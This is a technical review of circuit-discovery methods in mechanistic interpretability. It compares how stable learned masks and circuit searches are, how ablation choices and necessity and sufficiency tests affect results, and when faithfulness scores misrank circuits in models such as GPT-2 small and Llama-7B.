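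The random-weight control is worth running on component masks. A random language model has no right answers, so the targets would have to be its own outputs. Output-changing tests would use its output on the source prompt, and output-preserving tests its output on the base prompt, leaving out pairs where the two outputs agree. We expect ten components of a random model to score much lower than the 2023 mask, which scored 84 and 82 percent. But Davies and colleagues don't report running this control, and the nearly random autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues did better than most people would have guessed.

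### Two circuits with little in common

Even in a trained model, the search may have several good solutions. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for them deliberately, mainly in GPT-2 small. They used the method of Yu and colleagues to select connections between components, of which the model has about 32,500, and set every other connection to zero. Once they have one circuit, they search again with an extra term in the loss:

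overlap penalty = sum of the selection probabilities of the first circuit's connections ÷ number of connections in the model

On the task with Mary and John, this gave two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, but they share only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1 percent. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is about twice what chance would give, though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. With different random seeds and no penalty, two circuits overlapped by 18.5 percent.

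One of the paper's own figures suggests that the two circuits are not independent ways of doing the task. With the first circuit removed, the rest of the model picks the right name only 46 percent of the time, although it still contains 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. If the second circuit were independent, the model should still have been able to do the task. Either the 96 connections that the circuits share do something essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

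Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times. When only the seeds differed, just 20 of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all 20 circuits. With the penalty, just 11 of 7,382 did, and average accuracy stayed above 99 percent. They conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core. But requiring a connection to appear in every run is very strict, because one that the search selects 90 percent of the time has only a 12 percent chance of appearing in all 20. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them, so even 11 is a sign of some shared structure.

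The numbers most relevant to component masks are in an appendix. The two circuits overlap by 64.2 percent when we count components instead of connections. Each circuit includes at least two thirds of all components, so random sets of the same size would overlap by about 54 percent. The experiment therefore shows that the same components can be wired in very different ways, but not that two small, separate sets of heads can each do the task.

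### How much depends on zeros and two names

Two choices make it easier to find different circuits. The first is setting a connection to zero, which puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, where a circuit may do well through an unusual mechanism. The second is comparing only two names, which lets a circuit pass even if it gives both a negligible probability.

Chen and colleagues report results that help to measure both effects. One comes from ACDC, a method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. They varied the order in which ACDC tests the heads of a layer, which should not affect the result. When they replaced removed signals with values from another prompt, 29 percent of the connections selected in any run appeared in every run. When they used zeros instead, only 4 percent did.

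The other result comes from Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over connections and also uses replacement values from other prompts. When the loss was computed only on the task's answers, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 percent. That overlap rose to 34 percent with a loss that penalized differences between the circuit's and the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and accuracy fell by less than two points.

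The zeros and the narrow scoring account for much, but not all, of the disagreement between circuits. The second comparison also matters for the variable-binding study, whose loss compares the logits of only two digits. A loss over the whole vocabulary might make its masks more repeatable.

### A circuit with three connections

Chen and colleagues took the 11 connections that all 20 circuits shared and tried every smaller combination. The smallest circuit they found has three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0), and then to the output. With everything else set to zero, this circuit picks the right name 86.7 percent of the time.

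The wiring suggests how the circuit could score "Mary" above "John". The middle connection supplies only the head's value input, which determines what the head copies. The inputs that determine where it attends receive nothing, so it should attend to every word equally and pass on an average of the prompt, in which the repeated name, "John", counts twice. In earlier work on copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues found that this head lowers the scores of words that have already appeared. If it lowers the score of "John" about twice as much as that of "Mary", "Mary" will score higher.

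That would be counting names, not working out who receives the drink. Chen and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it would be easy to test with prompts in which each name appears twice, such as "Then, Mary and John met Mary's sister. John gave a drink to". If the explanation is right, the three-connection circuit should lose its advantage on these prompts, while we would expect the whole model to still answer "Mary".

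Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections are not essential. When they removed all three from circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 percent. A search that excluded all three found no circuit with an accuracy above 80 percent on the full task. The same search succeeded when they split the prompts by word order and ran it on each half separately. But within each half the right answer is always in the same position, either the first name mentioned or the second, so these circuits may have solved an easier problem.

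Removing any one of the three connections from the otherwise complete model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. This is hard to explain, because the three connections form a single chain, and removing one already breaks it.

They also support their view with a mathematical argument. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, two circuits must give nearly the same outputs. They treat each circuit's effect as a sum of separate contributions. They show only that the two circuits' outputs resemble each other, and they assume that these outputs also resemble the full model's.

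The argument is weak for small component masks. If we record one logit difference per prompt and can distinguish 1,000 values of it, each prompt gives about 10 bits. A ten-component mask takes 85 bits to specify, so from the ninth prompt on, the argument no longer guarantees that a second mask has the same behavior. For the circuits of more than a thousand connections, by the same calculation, the guarantee holds for up to about 700 prompts.

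### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also found circuits that differ from run to run, but drew a different conclusion. Their main task is plain copying. The model sees five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and must then produce the sixth. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran ACDC on three fresh samples per condition, producing 75 circuits. They replaced the values of removed connections with values from an altered prompt, not with zeros.

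Two circuits for the same word-frequency band overlapped by 79 percent on average in the smallest model and 38 percent in the largest. Circuits for different bands overlapped by only one to three percentage points less, so differences between their lists of connections are not enough to show that the model handles rare words with a partly different mechanism.

To test whether the connections that appeared in only one band's circuit were specialised for that band, Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the core that all five conditions share. The gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent as large as on the connections' own band. A circuit found from one sample of a band also did about as well on test prompts from another sample of that band as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

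They then varied how strictly they defined the shared core. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Circuits can therefore share most of their working parts even when very few connections appear in all of them, which is a good reason not to read too much into the 11 connections common to 20 circuits in GPT-2 small.

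The results were similar on a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, where circuits from one band transferred to the other bands with 94 to 99 percent efficiency.

### Many mechanisms or many descriptions

The two papers agree that a single search does not identify *the* circuit for a task, but they give different reasons. Chen and colleagues believe that the model contains many mechanisms that can each do the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues believe that their circuits all describe one computation, and that they differ because the search has to choose arbitrarily among interchangeable connections.

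Transfer alone cannot show that two circuits use the same mechanism. Two quite different mechanisms for copying would both work on common and rare words, so each would pass the other's tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, circuits overlapped by 79 percent within a rule and 21 percent across rules, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This check does not cover the harder, disputed case of two mechanisms that give the same answer, because the two rules require different answers.

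The shared core is better evidence for a single computation, and so is an experiment that swapped activations at the last word between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94 percent of the time, as it did for swaps within a band. Even so, the paper describes its evidence as showing that searches are unstable and that small circuits are not unique, and it leaves open whether the model also has several independent pathways.

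For the copying task, we find the interpretation that the circuits perform a single computation more convincing. The question is open for GPT-2 small because Chen and colleagues did not test whether their low-overlap circuits carry the same information at intermediate steps.

Even in a network small enough to search completely, there can be more than one valid circuit. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in small networks trained on logical functions. Many circuits made no errors, each had several valid interpretations, and the number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network. A better search would not help in such cases, because more than one explanation passes the tests. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a second 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, in which a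 widely used gradient-based method found markedly different circuits when the prompts were only paraphrased.

### Stable selection and its limits

Anani and colleagues propose a way to keep only the components that a search selects reliably. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, run the search on what is left, and repeat 1,000 times. A component is "in" if the search selects it in more than a share τ of runs (95 percent, for instance) and "out" if the search omits it that often. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out of the circuit.

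The result carries a guarantee. With 99.9 percent confidence, every "in" or "out" decision stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where r is the following value rounded down:

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the method covers only one change (r = 1). Covering five changes requires p to be at least 0.89, which would leave about ten of the 90 training examples in the variable-binding study. On the Mary and John task, the method matched the ordinary search's 100 percent accuracy with 58 percent fewer connections.

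Anani and colleagues used methods that score components or connections and keep the highest-scoring ones. They could reuse most of the computation between runs, so 1,000 runs took only about 2.4 times as long as one. A learned mask must be retrained for each run, so 20 to 50 runs is more realistic. That is enough to estimate how often the search selects each component, but not to certify it.

A stable result can still be wrong, because repeating the search removes only errors that vary from run to run, not those built into the tests, the loss or the penalty. The mask trained only on Value Dependence would probably select late MLPs in every run, and the search for a carry digit in Llama would keep finding the tens digit of the answer.

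An unstable component can also be a real part of the mechanism. Suppose heads C and D do the same job and the sparsity penalty allows only one of them. Each will appear in about half the runs, and a method that keeps only reliable components will drop both. Counting how often the two appear *together* helps to explain such cases:

| C selected | D selected | Both selected | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
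| 10 of 20 runs | 10 of 20 runs | 0 | either one will do |
| 10 of 20 runs | 10 of 20 runs | about 5 | unrelated choices |
| 10 of 20 runs | 10 of 20 runs | 10 | they work only as a pair |

### A procedure for component masks

The researcher starts by training about 20 masks with the same number of components. Each run should use a new random seed and a new sample of the training examples, and all runs should use the same separate test set. Changing only the seed may not be enough, because if every mask value starts at 0.5, as in the method of Yan and colleagues, a new seed may change little more than the order of the examples. The masks could then agree strongly only because the runs were nearly identical.

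The next figures are the selection frequency of every component and the pair counts above. With 20 runs these frequencies are rough. A component selected in 18 of them is compatible with a true selection rate anywhere from 70 to 97 percent. For comparison, a random ten-component mask would include a given component of LLaMA-13B 0.6 percent of the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the connections that most runs select. No single run produced this majority mask, so its change and preserve accuracies need to be measured separately.

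The third step is to search for a rival with the overlap penalty adapted to components:

new loss = original loss + λₒ × sum of the mask values of the components in the first mask

Raising λₒ step by step shows how the two accuracies change as the overlap falls. In the extreme case, the search can't use any of the first mask's components. If the best rival mask then does no better than random components, the first mask contains something that the search can't replace. If the rival does nearly as well as the first mask, the first mask is not the only one that works.

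A successful rival does not have to be a second mechanism. When researchers patch components into an intact run, two masks with nothing in common may be two stages of one route, with early heads that fetch the value of x and later ones that pass it on. Three experiments can tell these cases apart. Here P and Q are the two sets, and Q acts later:

| Experiment | Two separate routes, each sufficient | Two stages of one route |
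|---|---|---|
| Keep only P, then only Q | each preserves the answer | neither does |
| Patch only P, then only Q | at most one changes the answer | both change it |
| Patch P and hold Q at its base values | same result as patching P alone | the answer stays the same |

The second row assumes that separate routes compete. If P carries the new value and Q still carries the old one, the stronger route determines the output, and the same route should determine it when the researcher patches Q instead. Two non-overlapping masks that both score above 80 percent on output-changing tests are therefore more likely to be stages of one route. Chen and colleagues found their circuits with the keep-only design, in which two separate routes can both succeed. This is another reason their result does not directly apply to patched component masks.

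Finally, the researcher needs prompts on which the competing masks give different results. For the three-connection circuit, these are the prompts that mention both names equally often. For the variable-binding masks, source prompts that change x, y and the operation at once would work. If the researcher can't find such prompts, the report should list the masks that fit, with their selection frequencies.

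Davies and colleagues don't report this procedure for their masks, which were trained on change and preserve tests, and the separate studies by Chen, Bayat Makou and Anani and their colleagues didn't test masks of that kind. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave learned masks in general to future work. The closest thing to a repeat is Yan and colleagues' search on the variable-binding data, which found five of the heads in the 2023 mask. The two masks overlap by 43 percent if both also include MLP 27, and by 33 percent otherwise. Two random sets of ten would usually share nothing, so the searches clearly respond to something in the model. But at least four of the ten components in each mask depended on the method or the run.

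## Accuracy retained when everything else is removed

The keep-only test removes every component outside the selected set and measures how much of the model's accuracy remains. This tests whether the selected components can do the task, whereas running a search twenty times only shows which components it tends to select. The keep-only test is one of four experiments that researchers can run on the same set, and a circuit that passes one may fail another.

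### Four experiments on one circuit

All four experiments use a clean prompt, on which the model gives the right answer, and a similar corrupted prompt that lacks the information that determines the answer. For the task with Mary and John, the corrupted prompt might name three different people instead of repeating a name. Miller and colleagues derive the four experiments from two choices: which prompt to run, and whether to patch the circuit or its complement with activations from the other prompt.

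| Experiment | Prompt being run | Part patched from the other prompt | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the circuit | clean | circuit | the model loses the answer |
| Restore the circuit | corrupted | circuit | the answer returns |
| Keep only the circuit | clean | complement | the answer stays |
| Restore all but the circuit | corrupted | complement | the answer stays missing |

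Restoring the circuit, or keeping only the circuit, tests whether it is sufficient to produce the answer. Removing the circuit, or restoring everything except the circuit, tests whether it is necessary. The output-changing tests in earlier sections are closest to restoring the circuit, because they copy the selected components into a run that otherwise leads to a different answer.

When components combine their signals, one of them can be sufficient for a task without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose A and B both feed a later part of the model, and a researcher proposes A alone as the circuit. If the later part acts as an OR gate, A is sufficient but not necessary, because either signal is enough for the right answer. The reverse is true of an AND gate, where the model needs both signals.

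| Experiment | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | answer stays (fail) | answer lost (pass) |
| Restore A | answer returns (pass) | answer still missing (fail) |
| Keep only A | answer stays (pass) | answer lost (fail) |
| Restore all but A | answer returns (fail) | answer still missing (pass) |

A circuit containing both A and B would pass all four experiments in either case.

The results can also differ when one component feeds another, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" example. The late neuron on its own passes both experiments that patch the circuit but fails the keep-only test. It also fails when researchers restore everything else, because it then recomputes its normal output and the model outputs "Prize" again. Patching only the selected set therefore can't distinguish a whole circuit from its last stage.

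The keep-only test suits a claim about a whole task. Some masks are meant to find only the last stage or a middle stage. Keeping only the ten components of the 2023 variable-binding mask, for example, should ruin the model's arithmetic even if they do carry the value of x.

A search that rewards only keep-only accuracy and small size does not reward including both branches of an OR gate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, tested this with several kinds of search on GPT-2 small. When they patched corrupted activations into a clean run, learned masks found the AND connections but only some of the OR connections, and the mask's starting values influenced which ones. This may explain some of the differences between repeated searches. The researchers therefore added a second loss term that measures the opposite case, where clean activations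 are patched into a corrupted run. With this term, two learned circuits of 1,000 connections for the task with Mary and John differed in about 90 fewer places on average, out of a possible 2,000.

They also compared the gates with the known roles of the model's heads. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, and the AND gates usually joined heads with different roles.

### Backup heads

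*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) first mapped the circuit in GPT-2 small for the task with Mary and John. It also described the Backup Name Mover heads, which take over when researchers disable the regular Name Movers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so gives it an obvious reason to develop backups.

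A backup makes the main component look unimportant. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, explain this with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so removing her throw has no effect on the outcome. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits, removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle intact.

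They did the equivalent in GPT-2 small. Corrupting only the regular Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 0.14, while corrupting only the backups lowered it by 0.74, so the backups looked five times as important. They then held random selections of later components at their clean values so that those components could not compensate. Averaged over many selections, the effect was 1.16 for the regular Name Movers and 0.60 for the backups.

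The 0.74 is surprising if the backups do nothing in the undisturbed model. They may contribute something there, or the corrupted activations may push the model towards a wrong name as well as removing information about the right one.

### What a removal test measures

To put necessity on the same scale as faithfulness, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a measure called kill:

kill = (full model − circuit corrupted) ÷ (full model − all candidate components corrupted)

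Each term is an average logit difference. A kill of 1 means removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every candidate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses a related measure called completeness, on which a perfect circuit scores 0, so readers need to check whether a higher or lower necessity score is better.

A circuit can do well on sufficiency even if it does badly on necessity. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested circuits of 20 neurons for 16 story prompts. Fourteen circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but removing the circuit cut the right word's probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases. For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but removing it left much of the probability intact, as we would expect from an OR gate. Removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect.

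*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found the reverse while studying how models process whether a word refers to a living thing. The circuits that could do the task were often large, but corrupting just the 20 highest-ranked connections brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models. This happens when a task needs many connections at once, because cutting a few of them is enough to break it.

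A large drop can also mean that the researcher has damaged something many tasks need. To check for this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues remove the circuit for one task and measure the damage to others:

net = kill on the circuit's own task (at most 1) − average kill on the other tasks

On Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient-based search matched the strongest methods on kill in four of five tasks. Its net score was negative in three, meaning that removing those circuits damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the task each circuit was found for. The search repeatedly ranked the same heads near the top for different tasks.

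A successful removal also does not identify a unique circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed each of their 75 copying circuits in turn, and accuracy fell to zero for 69 of them and to at most 0.44 percent for the rest. Yet the circuits differ from run to run, and removing any one presumably also removes the core they share.

A search method tends to score best on the experiment it optimises. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method learns which sets of heads do the most damage when corrupted, while Matryoshka Attribution corrupts everything outside the set during training. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, Matryoshka Attribution had higher faithfulness in eight, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method had higher kill in twelve.

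### The 72-head circuit

In 2024, Prakash and colleagues ran a keep-only test on 72 heads in Llama-7B, which they then sorted with object, label and position tests. To find these heads, they first worked back from the output on 300 prompts and collected 90 heads, each acting at a particular token. They then measured how much each head added to the circuit's accuracy with a chosen subset of the others disabled, and dropped heads that added less than 1 percent. This step can reveal redundant heads, but it also means that the final circuit may include heads that do little in the undisturbed model.

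They replaced the activations of all but 72 heads with averages and measured accuracy on 500 prompts with seven boxes each. They also tested the same 72 heads, without a new search, in three fine-tuned versions of the model: Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on conversations, and Goat and FLoat, which were fine-tuned on arithmetic problems.

| Model | Full model | 72 heads kept | Random heads kept | Ratio |
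|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The ratio of 1.00 is impressive because the circuit has only 72 of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads. But Prakash and colleagues kept every MLP layer, since they were studying how information moves between tokens, which is the job of attention heads. The MLPs hold about two thirds of the weights in each layer. The result therefore shows only that the 72 heads can match the full model's accuracy with every MLP in place.

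The ten random circuits are a weak control, although they had the same number of heads at each token position as the real circuit. Guessing among the seven objects in a prompt would give an accuracy of 0.14, but the random circuits scored about 0.00, probably because they stopped the model from naming any of the objects. Any set of heads that preserved the ability to name them would have scored higher, even without information about which box held which object. A stricter control would keep most of the circuit and replace one group of heads with random ones.

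The circuit and the full model can also have equal accuracy without answering the same prompts correctly. With both at 66 percent accuracy, they could both be right on the same 66 percent of prompts, or on as few as 32 percent (66 + 66 − 100). If their successes were independent, exactly one of them would be right on about 45 percent of prompts. Reporting how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, whether right or wrong, would be more informative.

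Most of the improvement from fine-tuning in the two arithmetic models lies outside the 72 heads, even though their ratios look high. Goat is 16 points more accurate than Llama-7B with all heads, but 7 points more accurate with only the 72 heads. For FLoat, the gains are 16 and 6 points. When Prakash and colleagues repeated their search on these two models, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one. They concluded that fine-tuning adds components to an existing circuit, which fits both results.

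### How the ablation changes the score

Prakash and colleagues made several choices that could have been different, such as using averages and keeping the MLPs. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or smaller features |
| What to cut | components, connections, or whole paths from input to output |
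| Replacement value | zero, an average, a value from another prompt, or noise |
| Token positions | all of them, or only some |
| Direction | destroy the clean signal, or restore it |
| Set to patch | the circuit, or its complement |

No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices.

They then varied how they measured the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which had recovered 87 percent of GPT-2 small's logit difference in the original test. That test replaced components outside the circuit with their averages over prompts that name three different people, and it treated each token position separately.

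| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut connections instead of whole components | much higher |
| Use values from other prompts instead of averages | lower |
| Ablate at every token position | lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | higher |
| Average the percentages for individual prompts | much higher |

The circuit also scored higher on prompts that name the giver first than on prompts that name the recipient first. On the test that best matches the original claim, which cuts connections at specific token positions, the circuit's median score was well over 100 percent. A score above 100 percent means the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does. This can happen when the ablation removes signals that normally reduce that lead.

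An invented example illustrates the last row of the table. Suppose the logit difference between the right and wrong names is 1 on one prompt and 4 on another for the full model, and 2 and 3 for the circuit. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100 percent of the average logit difference. But it recovers 200 percent on the first prompt and 75 percent on the second, so the average of the per-prompt percentages is 137.5 percent.

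Such errors also cancel out in the real circuit. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model scored the right name barely higher than the wrong one on those prompts, which put the ratio's denominator near zero. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

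The replacement value matters because ablation can add false information as well as remove true information. If we replace a head's activation with its value on a prompt about Gary, later components lose "Mary" but may receive "Gary". In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call these effects deletion and spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with whichever constant changes the model's predictions least. Zero and an average are also constants, and no constant carries information about the individual prompt, so any extra damage they cause must come from the replacement value.

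On the task with Mary and John, replacing the median component's output with the best constant did only 11 percent as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33 percent as much as replacing it with its average. Most of these components' apparent importance under the usual ablations therefore came from spoofing. In a keep-only test, however, researchers may fit constants for thousands of removed parts, which risks tuning the ablated model to the task.

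Some results are less sensitive to the replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that replacing circuits with zeros or with averages gave similar drops in accuracy, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.97. The average necessity of circuits from one search method was 0.56 with zeros and 0.59 with averages. For another method it was 0.11 and 0.14, so the choice of search method mattered far more than the choice of ablation. But these experiments removed the circuit, whereas a keep-only test usually replaces much more of the model, so spoofing can affect the result more.

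### A correct circuit that depends on the ablation

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary trained model, so Miller and colleagues tested which ablation recovers the true circuit in tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had written from a known program. One program computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". In this transformer, an attention head has a direct connection from the input, and the model uses that connection only to get the position of each character.

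Positions are the same in every string, so the position information survives if researchers replace the connection's value with the value from another string. The program still works, which means the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. But replacing the value with zero removes the position information and the program fails, which means the connection does belong.

Conmy and colleagues, who developed ACDC, had earlier used this model to compare three search methods, including a learned mask. They counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, which is right when ablation uses zeros, but the searches used values from other prompts. All three methods appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit with the same kind of ablation as the searches and had all three methods ablate connections. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

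The choice of ablation therefore helps define the task. If the ablated parts are set to zero, a circuit for the Mary and John prompts must include whatever makes the model answer with a name at all. Ablated parts set to their averages over similar prompts still supply that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name is right.

### Learned masks on the 2025 benchmark

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues fixes these choices so that researchers can compare search methods. It ablates the complement with activations from a specified source prompt and computes:

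faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) ÷ (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is the logit of the base prompt's answer minus that of the source prompt's answer. The empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 2 and the empty circuit −3, the simple ratio is 50 percent. But the circuit has recovered 5 of the 7 points between the empty circuit and the full model, or 71 percent. Correcting the results of Prakash and colleagues in a similar way, with guessing as the baseline, would lower Goat's ratio only from 0.89 to 0.87.

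The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them, and summarises the curve with two areas:

CPR = area under the faithfulness curve

CMD = area between the faithfulness curve and 1

A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0.7 at nearly every size has a CPR of about 0.7 and a CMD of about 0.3. If the faithfulness is 1.3 instead, CPR rises to about 1.3 but CMD is still about 0.3. A method can therefore score well on CPR by finding components that support the answer, but to score well on CMD it has to reproduce the model's behavior, which means also including the components that work against the answer.

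Mueller and colleagues tested uniform gradient sampling, Li and Janson's method for learning a mask that preserves the model's outputs while selecting as few connections as possible. The main alternatives were attribution methods, which use gradients to estimate the effect of each connection separately. The middle three columns of the table give CMD, for which lower is better, while higher is better in the last column.

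| Method | GPT-2 small, Mary and John | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Mary and John | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Recovery of a known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Attribution (EAP-IG, inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Attribution (EAP-IG, activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
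| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The learned mask did about as well as attribution on the Mary and John task and clearly worse on multiple choice. It selects connections jointly, which should help with gates, but this gave it no visible advantage. It also needed too much memory for the larger models, so the comparison covers only two small ones.

For the last column, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a known circuit for the Mary and John task. The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it, so random rankings should average 0.5. The random ranking scored 0.44, and with noise that large, the learned mask's 0.74 is not clearly different from 0.71 or even 0.81. Exact patching did much worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for its uneven results. Exact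 patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of connections measured separately may not predict their joint effect.

Using the same replacement values in the search as in the test mattered more than the choice between masks and attribution. On GPT-2 small, a simpler attribution method had a CMD of 0.03 when it used source-prompt activations, as the benchmark's test does. Its CMD was 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with fitted constants.

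These results are weak evidence about masks over whole components, because the benchmark counts a selected component as all of its outgoing connections, which makes component circuits look large and score poorly. On GPT-2 small, a component version of the gradient method had a CMD of 0.27, compared with 0.03 for the connection versions. In the later competition on this benchmark, Arad and colleagues report that combining several searches and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

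### Keeping components or keeping connections

Suppose a search selects one of the fifty connections that leave a head. A keep-only test can preserve just that connection, or the head's whole output and therefore all fifty. Most studies preserve the whole output, even when their search selected individual connections.

Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all five word-frequency conditions of their copying task and ablated everything else. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only the shared connections, raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12 to 97 percent. Most of the largest model's accuracy therefore depended on connections that the search had not selected, and reporting only the 97 percent would make the shared connections look like almost the entire circuit.

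The 85 points come from a deliberately incomplete circuit, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. The full circuits in that model were already about 88 percent accurate with only their selected connections, so extra connections could add at most about 12 points.

Keeping more connections doesn't always raise the score. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* recovered more of the logit difference when they kept only the specified connections than when they kept whole components, presumably because some of the extra connections worked against the correct name.

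The appropriate test of a component mask keeps all outgoing connections, because the mask doesn't specify which ones matter. But if a researcher then draws a circuit diagram with arrows between the selected components, they need to test those arrows separately by cutting every connection not drawn.

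## When a higher faithfulness score belongs to the worse circuit

When two searches return circuits of the same size, researchers usually report the one with the higher faithfulness score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is the right choice. They call it misranking when the higher-scoring circuit reproduces the model's answers less well than the other.

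One proposed explanation is context distortion. A keep-only test replaces the signals outside a circuit, which changes the inputs to the components inside it. One circuit may happen to perform better than another on those altered inputs, and so score higher, without being closer to what the model normally does.

### Two measurements of the same circuit

Their main faithfulness score compares probabilities. If p is the full model's probability for a possible answer and q is the circuit's, then:

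score = −(average over prompts of the sum, over all answers, of p × log(p ÷ q))

The sum is called the KL divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, so 0 is the best possible score. The yardstick is simpler:

answer agreement = share of runs in which the circuit's top answer is the full model's top answer

The full model's answers are the targets even when they are wrong. Each task has 100 validation prompts for the score and 100 different test prompts for answer agreement. The score replaces the removed signals with values from other prompts, averages or zeros. Answer agreement always uses values from other prompts, with three source prompts for each test prompt.

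Four of the fourteen tasks use ordinary trained models with published circuits: the Mary and John task, completing a date range with a later year ("Greater-Than"), completing the documentation of a Python function, and spelling an acronym. The other ten use small models from InterpBench, a benchmark of models whose circuits are known. The Greater-Than task is scored on whether the year is later, not on whether it matches the model's year.

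To keep search methods out of the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made the competing circuits by hand. They replaced some parts of the published or known circuit with the same number of parts from outside it. They swapped a single part, or 5, 10, 20, 50 or 75 percent of the circuit, usually making 30 versions at each level, and kept every version however badly it performed. The table gives the share of pairs of edited circuits that the score misranked. The figure in brackets is the average loss of answer agreement in those pairs, in percentage points.

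| Task | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On the InterpBench tasks, the rates ranged from 0.7 to 16.3 percent with values from other prompts and from 8.4 to 70.2 percent with zeros.

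The loss from trusting the score also depends heavily on the replacement values. Of the 50,535 pairs across the four tasks in the table, choosing the circuit with the higher score loses five or more points of answer agreement in 333 (0.7 percent) when the replacement values come from other prompts, and in 10,607 (21 percent) when they are zeros.

In the worst cases, the higher score goes to a circuit that is plainly broken. In one InterpBench model, the known circuit agrees with the full model 99.9 percent of the time, while 30 versions with three quarters of its connections swapped agree 11 percent of the time on average. All 30 scored higher than the known circuit when activations outside the circuit were replaced with zeros, but none did when values from other prompts were used instead.

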